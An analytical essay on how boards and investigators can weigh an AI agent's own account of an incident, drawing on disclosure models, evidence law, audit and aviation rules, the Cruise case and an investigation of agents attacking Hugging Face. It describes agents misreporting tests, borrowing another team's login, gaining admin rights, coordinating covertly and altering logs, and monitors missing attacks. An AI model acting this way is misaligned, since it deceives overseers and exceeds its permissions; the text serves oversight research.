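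The form worked more consistently than the instruction. With the instruction, the rate still ranged from 0.5% to 20.5% across models, while no model exceeded 2% with the form. However, every task in the study had failed, so a model that always reported failure would have got a perfect score for honesty. Zhu and colleagues didn't check whether the form also makes models deny real successes. They also changed the wording and the fields at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped.

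In that study, a tool had failed, often while a user pressed for an answer, and the models had done nothing wrong. Fayyazi and colleagues gave the same form to agents that had broken a rule after seeing the fact that forbade the action, and the results were much less encouraging. The form reduced false reports by 49 percentage points for Muse Glimmer and 11 for Qwen 3.8, but made almost no difference for Gemma 4. For gpt-oss, false reports rose from 16% to 42% because the model used the form to claim that it had complied.

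The form helped most with the models whose internal activity most clearly contained the deciding fact, plausibly because a form can bring out a fact the model is able to use, but otherwise gives it one more place to state something false. Even for Muse Glimmer, the benefit depended on the situation. In another experiment, where the agent kept working after the violation, candid reports rose from 19% to 45%, but false ones barely fell, from 31% to 29%. The extra candid reports mostly replaced reports that were neither candid nor false, such as omissions.

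Fayyazi and colleagues had more success preventing the violations. They screened each action before it ran, steered the model away from the first suspect action and sent later suspect actions to an approver. Across three models, the share of runs that ended in both a violation and a false report fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

Forms also work better when each answer includes evidence that someone can check. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that briefly tested a plugin with a simulated client, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It hung at the next attempt. If the agent had reported only that the plugin started with a simulated client, it would have been accurate and the user would have known what remained to be tested. The researchers propose that agents attach such evidence to each claim, but they haven't tested whether this changes readers' decisions.

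A report can be specific and honest even when the work it describes isn't good enough. In one file review by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the rest for certain patterns, so readers could see where the gaps were. But it still missed two planted defects, both in files it had read in full.

### Giving an opponent the same record

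An opponent can look for problems that the designers of a form didn't anticipate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between informed parties brings out the truth. In their model, as in Milgrom's earlier one, the parties can withhold facts but can't misstate them.

Suppose the panel in the billing case believes whatever it reads and never wonders what is missing. The agent shows it the successful repair, and the panel is ready to leave the agent running. A critic who wants the agent shut down then points to the borrowed login and the deleted test, and the panel leans towards a permanent shutdown. If the full facts justify only a short suspension, the agent gains by showing whatever supports that milder decision. Whenever the panel is about to be too lenient or too harsh, one side has a reason to reveal more, so even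 a trusting panel ends up with the decision it would have made from the complete record.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) reach a similar result in *Competition in Persuasion* for senders who choose tests. In the earlier example with 100 systems, a system's best test led the panel to keep 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones running. A critic could respond with a test that identifies those 30 unsafe systems, and the panel would then judge all 100 correctly. While the panel is uncertain about a system, the critic gains from further testing if the panel plans to keep it running, and the system gains if the panel plans to shut it down. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, testing therefore stops only when the panel knows the truth.

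Real critics may not meet the conditions behind these results. The critic needs the same access as the system. A critic that receives only the agent's first account of the billing run can complain that the account is short, but it cannot know about the 25th test. In the testing model, each side must also be able to run any test, including one that builds on the other side's result. A critic with a small budget may have to accept the tests the system chose.

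The agent and its critic must not both benefit from the same wrong decision. Suppose the panel can leave an agent running, suspend it, or suspend every agent built on the same model. A critic that is another copy of that model and favours its own survival may argue hard for suspending this one agent. But neither would gain by revealing a fault in their shared weights, even if that fault justifies suspending them all. A critic from another developer has less reason to hide such a fault, though it may have a commercial reason to exaggerate it.

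Language models also don't always pursue their assigned interest, and unlike the senders in the disclosure model, they can make false statements. A critic rewarded for shutdowns might invent violations. Requiring both sides to cite numbered actions in the log would make this easier to catch. It would also help with framing, since one account might say "retired" and the other "deleted", but both would have to cite action 35.

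The critic can be useful even if it loses the argument. In Brenner and colleagues' experiments, people who read both sides of a legal dispute were less confident than those who read only one, and it is better for a panel to be less confident before it checks the record.

### Giving the deciders no account

An ideal reader is never worse off for receiving a document, because they can ignore it. Withholding the system's account therefore makes sense only for readers who can't discount it properly. The experiments on one-sided evidence suggest that many people can't, and that a warning on the cover would not help them much.

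How much the deciders lose by not seeing the agent's account depends on the account. In the billing run, they would lose almost nothing without the agent's first account, since the log contains everything in it and more. If the agent had filled in the form accurately, withholding the form would mean losing a quick guide to the few actions that matter among the 40. In a run with thousands of actions, they might never find the ones that matter without such a guide.

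Withholding disclosures that agents were trained to make could deprive deciders of much more information. When Lee, Chen and Korbak set their strongest monitors to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, the monitors missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. Deciders who heard only from such a monitor would not learn about the attacks it missed. These agents had special training, so withholding an ordinary account would probably lose less information.

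Decision-makers would also lose the system's explanation of how it understood an ambiguous instruction. That explanation can be unreliable about the system's motive, as the Mythos 5 case shows, but it can still suggest something to test, such as whether the system would have stopped if the instruction had been clearer.

If a company withholds the system's account but still gives the panel a critic's, the panel again reads only one side, this time slanted against the system. The panel might then shut down a useful system because nobody mentioned a permission recorded elsewhere in the log.

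A company could keep the account but show it only to investigators, not to the people making the decision. The investigators would use it to find relevant entries in the record and pass on only what those entries confirm. In the billing case, the panel would learn that the agent deleted a failing test at action 35, but would not read the agent's reasons or wording. The account could still influence the investigators, who might follow its leads and neglect everything else. To limit this, some of them could search the record before reading the account.

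## How courts, auditors and regulators treat accounts written by the party under review

American courts have long kept some accounts by interested parties from the people deciding a case. Auditors and air accident investigators read such accounts, but their rules call for other evidence as well. The reasons for these rules only partly apply to AI systems.

### A railroad's version of its own accident

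On 25 December 1940, a train hit a car at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts, severely injuring the driver, Hoffman, and killing his wife. Hoffman sued, claiming that the train had not rung a bell, blown a whistle or shown a proper headlight. Two days after the accident, a railroad official had interviewed the train's engineer, who signed a statement but died before the trial. The railroad wanted to use the statement as evidence.

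Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. One reason is that the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. A 1936 federal law made an exception for records that a business makes "in the regular course" of its work. The railroad argued that the statement qualified because taking statements after accidents was part of its regular work. The trial judge refused to admit the statement, and the jury awarded Hoffman about $34,000.

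The appeal court agreed with the judge. In *Hoffman v. Palmer*, Frank (1942) called the statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent", because the engineer knew he would probably be blamed. Frank relied partly on two older cases about streetcar conductors. In one, the court accepted a conductor's routine trip report as evidence of whether a woman had been on board, because he had no reason to misreport. In the other, the court rejected an accident report that company rules had required the conductor to write. Frank also quoted an earlier judge's remark that in the formal statements sailors make after a disaster at sea, "the waves are almost always mountain high".

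In a passage that Frank quotes, the legal scholar Wigmore gives three reasons to trust routine records. Habit makes the clerk accurate, people who deal with the business soon notice errors, and the clerk risks censure for mistakes. These safeguards are much weaker for an accident report. An employer is unlikely to censure an engineer for a report that clears them both.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result by looking at the document's purpose. Payrolls and bills of lading help to run a railroad, but accident statements are mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If routine record-keeping were enough to make a record admissible, any company could routinely record its own version of accidents and use it in court.

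The two tests can give different results for an AI agent. An incident explanation does badly on both because the system writes it when someone is already judging its conduct. A final work report, however, has an ordinary business purpose, which is to tell the user what the agent has done and what remains. The purpose test might therefore admit the first account of the billing run, which included the claim "All 24 tests pass". But Frank's test depends on what the author stood to gain, and an agent whose training rewarded reports of success has an incentive to slant even a routine one. A board would do better to consider the agent's incentives than the report's purpose.

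The railroad couldn't use its engineer's statement to clear itself, but today's federal rules would generally let an opponent use an employee's statement about his job against the employer. A board could similarly treat an agent's excuses as unproven and its admissions as worth following up, but it would still have to check the admissions because models sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

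### Summaries and partial statements

Courts also need summaries, since no jury can read ten years of a company's accounts. Crushendo's *FRE 1006 Summaries* notes that the committee behind the US Federal Rules of Evidence considered summaries the only practicable way to present such material. Rule 1006, reprinted in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, therefore allows a summary of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party offering the summary must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the court can order that party to produce them.

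A chart that only helps explain other evidence falls under the newer Rule 107. Jurors don't normally take such an aid into their deliberations, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024). A briefing slide about an AI incident can easily both explain the evidence and replace it.

Rule 1006 relies on an opponent who wants to find mistakes and has time to look. When analysis agents summarised the Hugging Face transcripts for METR, the investigators had access to the originals but only six days to use them. A board that receives a model's summary needs the underlying files and someone with the time and a reason to check the summary against them.

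Rule 106 deals with selective quotation. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it. The opponent can do this immediately because a correction later in the trial may not undo the first impression. The experiments on one-sided evidence suggest this precaution is sensible. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 extended the rule to unrecorded speech and lets the opponent complete a statement even over a hearsay objection (Arguello, 2023, *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence*).

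Rule 106 only allows a statement to be completed with other statements. If an agent wrote in its reasoning text that a deleted test had checked refund dates, a critic could insist that the board read that passage alongside the final report. If the agent never mentioned the test, there would be no statement to add, and the critic would have to submit the log as separate evidence.

### What auditors do with management's word

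The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on the reliability of evidence, AS 1105, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. It also prefers original documents to copies, and evidence auditors obtain directly to evidence they obtain through someone else. Outside evidence is harder for the company to falsify. For example, a company that wants to overstate its cash balance can alter its own ledger much more easily than its bank's.

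In the billing run, the customer database is the equivalent of the bank, because its own log would show the deployment team's login whatever the agent wrote in its report. A second AI model that has read only the agent's report is not an independent source in this sense, because all its information about the run comes from the agent.

Auditors also collect a letter in which executives confirm, for example, that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Under AS 2805, the PCAOB's standard on management representations, this letter doesn't substitute for the auditor's other work. If other evidence contradicts one of the statements, the auditor should investigate and reconsider how far to trust the rest. A board reviewing an AI agent could use the same rule. If the agent misreported its tests, the board would have reason to recheck what it said about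 logins.

The letter is still useful because it makes particular people responsible for particular claims, and an auditor whose client refuses to sign can't give a clean opinion. Under AS 2805, an auditor may also have to rely heavily on management's written confirmation when there is little outside evidence, as when management intends to close a line of business. An AI system's written statements, however, are least reliable when they describe its intentions, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Executives can at least expect people to compare their later conduct with what they signed.

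### Flight recorders and crew statements

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes the international rules for investigating air accidents as Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The annex gives investigators unhampered access to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and requires them to have the recorders read without delay. One recorder stores data such as speed and altitude, and another stores cockpit sound.

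Air accident investigators still interview the crew and the airline, because flight recorder data can show that a pilot pulled the nose up, but not what the pilot saw or thought was happening. Investigators can compare the pilot's memory with the recorded data, and a mismatch may turn out to be an honest mistake.

An AI transcript contains both kinds of recording. Tool results resemble the flight data, and the model's reasoning resembles the cockpit voice recording. Anthropic's monitor misjudged the Mythos 5 transcript because it relied on the model's reasoning on a point that the tool results contradicted.

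Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and others decide who is to blame. The annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, unless the authorities decide that the benefits of using them outweigh the harm to future investigations. Pilots who expect their statements to be used to convict them will say less. An AI system trained to confess raises a similar problem, and a board that both investigates and restricts the system can't keep its confessions separate from decisions about restricting it.

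The countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can also comment on the draft report. The investigating country must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comments. Attached comments at least let readers see who argued for what. A board that lets an AI system comment on the board's draft assessment could publish the exchange for the same reason, although publication wouldn't stop the comments from persuading the board.

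### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

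The Cruise case shows in unusual detail how a company under review can leave out the most important fact while many of its staff know it, although people, not an AI, wrote Cruise's accounts of the accident. Much of the detail comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

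The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again with the woman apparently underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and at 6:28 someone posted a link to a 45-second video of the whole event in the company's crisis channel.

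Senior leaders then decided not to change what they were telling the press, and staff kept telling reporters into that afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The leaders chose to play the full video for officials and wait for questions. Notes made before a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, record a company lawyer's view that the movement was the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it in the meeting.

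| Audience | What Cruise provided | What it said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 3 October | A 21-second video that ended before the dragging | Nothing, and it claimed an immediate stop |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. meeting, 3 October | A video that kept cutting out | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. meeting, 3 October | A video, though the two sides dispute which part the DMV saw | Nothing |
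| NHTSA, one-day report, 3 October | A written narrative | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. meeting, 3 October | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when officials asked |
| NHTSA, ten-day report, 10 October | The same narrative, with "no updates" | Nothing |
| CPUC, 19 October | Written answers and the full video | The answers mentioned pulling over, but not the woman under the car |
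| NHTSA, 30-day report, 3 November | A revised narrative | Said the car had pulled her forward |

The bad internet connection explains part of what the regulators missed, but not why Cruise's staff kept quiet. In the afternoon meeting, the video played properly and the staff still waited for officials to notice the movement. During the NHTSA meeting, the presenter also seems to have paused the video at the moment of impact, begun taking questions and forgotten to restart it.

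Connection problems did not affect the one-day report, for which NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it for Cruise said he didn't know about the dragging, but his reviewers included lawyers who had been at the NHTSA meeting. Some staff later said they had thought the form asked only about the collision. Requiring a description didn't prevent Cruise from omitting the dragging. A more specific question, such as "Did the vehicle move after it first stopped?", would have been harder to misread.

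While preparing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the incident too. No lawyer seems to have checked the report before he filed it.

### How the omission came out

Regulators learned about the dragging mainly from the video. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before it filed the one-day report. NHTSA staff watched it, saw the car start moving again and later raised this with Cruise. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency. *Forbes* published the story on 6 October, quoting a local politician, after Cruise did not answer a reporter's question about it.

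The DMV asked for the complete video on 10 October and received it three days later. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company.

In September 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission had opened a separate case, which Fortune (2024) reported could also bring a $1.5 million fine, and Cruise offered to pay $75,000.

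A criminal case followed. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If Cruise breaks the three-year agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge.

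Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence to date didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm pointed out that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on the first day, which would make little sense if Cruise meant to hide its contents. The firm gave less weight to second-hand reports that a participant in the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

The two findings may not contradict each other outright. Quinn Emanuel judged individual employees' conduct across many meetings, while the criminal charge concerned a company and a filing. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. But the prosecutors' description of events closely matches the law firm's, so the disagreement is over motive. The law firm, paid by the party under review, produced facts that prosecutors could use but reached a conclusion about intent that was more favourable to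 its clients. Boards should probably expect a similar pattern when an AI developer investigates its own model.

Even with full disclosure, Cruise kept its framing. When it published the inquiry, it wrote in a blog post that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her", and it mentioned the dragging in the next sentence.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

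Wigmore's three reasons for trusting routine records are weaker for AI. Clerks tend to get into the habit of accuracy because an honest entry is usually the least trouble, but a model's habits come from training, which can slant its routine reports as much as its incident explanations. Errors still get caught where other people depend on an entry and would notice a mistake, but many final reports go to one user who never checks them.

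The largest difference between a person's account and a model's is that the person can be punished for a false one. A witness swears an oath and risks prison for breaking it, and Cruise's staff could lose their jobs. As far as anyone knows, nobody can put a model under an oath that would matter to it. A developer can retrain a model that gave a false report, but this changes its later behaviour and doesn't make the earlier report more credible.

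Courts and regulators can punish the people and companies that rely on a model's account. If an executive has to sign an incident report, much as AS 2805 has management sign written representations to auditors, the executive has a reason to check what the model wrote. The signature restores the deterrent that is lost when a model writes the account, provided the executive has access to the record and doesn't simply sign the model's draft.

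Cross-examination also changes when a model wrote the account. The Supreme Court worried that admitting accident reports would let companies avoid cross-examination, and the engineer couldn't be cross-examined because he had died. Investigators can question a model for as long as they like, or put the same question to many copies that can't confer. However, the answers may change with the wording and timing of the question, as they did in Anthropic's interviews.

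Investigators can run a stored model again, which is its great advantage over a person. Resampling is roughly like sending the same engineer towards the same crossing a hundred times, with and without a car on the tracks, to learn how often he rings the bell, which nobody could do in practice.

The Cruise case involved both situations. In its recall notice, the company said that updated software would have kept the car still after the collision. Engineers could test that claim by running the old and new versions on data from the crash. The evidence on whether the staff meant to mislead anyone consisted of messages, notes and memories, and Quinn Emanuel warned that memories differ and fade.

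The developer has an interest in the result of any rerun, and it usually holds the model's weights and the test environment. It can therefore choose which reruns to make and which results to publish, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses his investigation. Reruns also need a realistic copy of the outside world as it was, including websites that may have changed since and people who responded to the model. A board could apply the principle of Rule 1006 and accept the developer's summary of its reruns only if outside investigators can examine every run and order new ones.

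## Rebuilding the record without the system's account

Reconstruction means using the record to establish what happened, without counting the system's own account as evidence of what happened. Investigators can still use the account, including the model's reasoning text, to decide where to look.

Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 attack on the company from the traces the attackers had left, while METR and Redwood used what OpenAI had stored about its agents. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for similar attacks. In all three cases, the answers depended heavily on which records had survived and who had chosen them.

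### Records the system can't alter

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events from an attacker whose language model the company couldn't identify. Staff had nobody to ask for an explanation, but they still built a timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

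Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from the fuller timeline that the company published later, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on an outside machine that the attackers had taken over and used as a base. The attackers fully controlled that machine and could have changed anything on it, so Hugging Face compared the actions with its own platform logs. An entry that appears in both places is much harder to fake, but the attackers had also got into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, so they may have had some access to its own logs too.

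Outside records can also reveal an incident that the developer hasn't recognised. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and learned that it was responsible for the attack when it heard they had already been revoked. Hugging Face, the victim, was still the better source at the end of July. Forlini (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

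A victim's logs are weak evidence of motive. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, which fits either motive.

Agents inside OpenAI often edited log files in their own workspaces. These edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate mechanism had written those. Separate logging reduced the problem but did not remove it, since agents did alter parts of some transcripts.

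The agents' message board was more exposed to tampering. It sat in a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that the store ran on. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way. It can't rule this out because it had no transcripts from the period when they held those rights. A copy made before agents gained the rights would have left less doubt.

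Repairs can destroy evidence too. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same store in late June, when one of them first gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the board's messages. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

Some records disappear because nobody keeps them long enough. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that agents' activity logs may need to be kept for a long time because some harms are slow to appear. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend that period when something needs investigating, and keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. At the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs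 for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

Thirty days can be far too short a time to keep transcripts. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August, the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026. Anthropic still had the transcript because the break-in was in one of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under the 30-day default, the transcript could have been deleted about six months before anyone looked for it.

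### Checking what is missing

When the METR and Redwood investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, they received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the steps in the attack. The investigators couldn't tell from these transcripts how many others existed.

The investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, every message should have appeared in one of them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of these to an agent. A closer search by OpenAI raised this to six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts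 held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

After two visits and two draft reports, the investigators had seen less than a third of what they were investigating. They had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data and have the report describe the data's limits. After the test, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board in the same series of tests.

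The investigators repeated the test on the enlarged collection of about 1,300 transcripts. For 93 of 100 new messages, they found the exact action that produced the message. For another six, they identified the probable agent but not the action, and one message remained unexplained. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost a stretch of activity when an agent's workspace was reset.

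A sample of 100 can't determine such a figure exactly. If 95.3% of messages had an author in the collection, about one sample in 20 would still show 99 or more successes out of 100. The sample alone therefore supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%".

The choice of starting point matters more than the sampling error. The test began with messages on one board, so it couldn't detect an agent that had joined the attack without posting there. The search that selected the transcripts would also have missed any agent that never touched the board. Some agents passed files to each other elsewhere, including through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. METR's scans suggest that this was a small share of the communication, but they covered only agents already in the collection. Investigators could look for any missing agents by taking random actions from Hugging Face's log and tracing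 them to transcripts in the same way.

Anthropic's first search had a similar problem and missed the January break-in. It covered only security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about internet access, so relying on that belief was risky. Staff noticed the missing runs while collecting transcripts for METR's outside investigation, before METR had read anything.

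The second search was about 3,400 times as large as the first. Anthropic included training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. This wider scope makes it much less likely that a mistaken belief about one test hid another incident. But the initial scan for signs of internet access could still miss a run that left no recognisable sign, and it wasn't designed to find misconduct that didn't involve the internet.

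### Choosing what to read

Once the collection is reasonably complete, someone has to decide which parts to read closely. If the system under review decides, the favourable items it picks prove little, as the earlier example of three good results out of ten showed. The developer shouldn't choose freely either. OpenAI's first selection had a sensible purpose, but it left the investigators with a minority of the evidence.

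A random sample lets the investigator calculate what the reading is likely to miss. Suppose a share *f* of a very large collection contains some kind of misconduct, and the investigator reads *n* transcripts at random. Each one is free of misconduct with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them are with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, the chance is

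- 100 transcripts: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63
- 300 transcripts: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

An investigator who reads 300 transcripts and finds no misconduct can be fairly confident that it affects less than 1% of the collection, provided they recognise every case they read. If misconduct affects 1% of transcripts and the investigator recognises only half the cases, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. AI analysts biased towards the agents they read about could easily miss half the cases.

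A random sample is a good way to estimate how common something is. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even at the low end, one agent had influenced a large part of the group.

Random sampling is a very poor way to find a single decisive event. One agent started the main message board. An investigator who picked 100 of the 1,300 transcripts at random would have had about an 8% chance of including that agent's. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the investigator would have to read 95% of the collection.

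In Anthropic's case, the four incidents took place in seven runs out of 481 million transcripts. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 230,000 chance of including any of the seven. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have had to read about 167 million transcripts, or 35% of the collection.

Investigators therefore have to search for decisive events deliberately, starting from the damage or the earliest known trace and working backwards. METR did this by tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, and found that an agent had started the board to ask for help after deciding that its task was impossible. A random sample afterwards can still show whether the search missed something common.

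### Putting events in order

The order of events can determine how a panel judges them. An agent that asked for permission before shutting down another team's computers behaved very differently from one that asked afterwards.

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover those within the time and computing power available. Agents sometimes saw the real time during a run, for example in a reply from a website, so the investigators estimated the times of the actions between those moments by assuming a steady pace.

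To check the method, METR hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches where agents seldom saw a clock. METR also obtained the exact times of 20 actions from OpenAI, and its estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

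This was good enough for a history of the whole attack, but it wouldn't always show which of two actions a minute apart came first. Logging the time of every action would avoid this problem with very little effort.

### Who controls the investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June, when an agent gained administrator access to the package store, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. That period excluded the boards that agents had been using in training since May and what agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

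The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agreement didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

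OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. In return, METR could describe the terms of the work and state at the top of the report whether the cuts mattered. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

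The most serious restriction was on the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model with altered evidence, the method that later overturned Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 attack. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators supervised access, on the developer's premises, to the same model version and software as in the original run. That could have kept the model secure while letting investigators test it.

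Critics of the arrangement called the team too small and the scope far too narrow. Some argued that the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigators could properly examine, and that the investigators should have insisted on the earlier records or withdrawn. Others objected to the word "independent", since OpenAI could cut the text and decide whether to invite the same people again. Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and that the public knew far more than it would have from OpenAI's own report.

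The investigators conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics are right about control, but some findings are better supported than others. The tracing test gives readers a good reason to believe the report's description of what agents did on the board between 8 and 13 July. There is no comparable check on anything outside those dates, and the report doesn't address what in training caused the behaviour.

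An investigator with legal powers could seek a court order for company records that METR could only request. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Such a charge could lead to a court order for records whether or not it succeeded.

The tools used to rebuild the record also need some independence from the system under investigation. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in its logs. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. The choice turned out to be a good one, but partly by luck, because Hugging Face still thought at the time that an open model might have been behind the attack.

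### What investigators should try to answer

METR had set out in July what it thought an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants investigators first to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on. They should also find out how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and how much further they might have gone. They should then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably fix it.

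The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this list, particularly on causes.

| Access that METR asks for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for users of the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
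| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without some of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If work began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September 2026, that period would end in early November. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare Anthropic's interpretation of that run with the evidence.

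Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors are circumstances such as its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. In the billing run, a possible system factor is training that rewarded passing tests by any means. The contextual factors include a configuration file that let the agent find another team's login. The cognitive error was the decision to use that login after the database had refused the agent's own.

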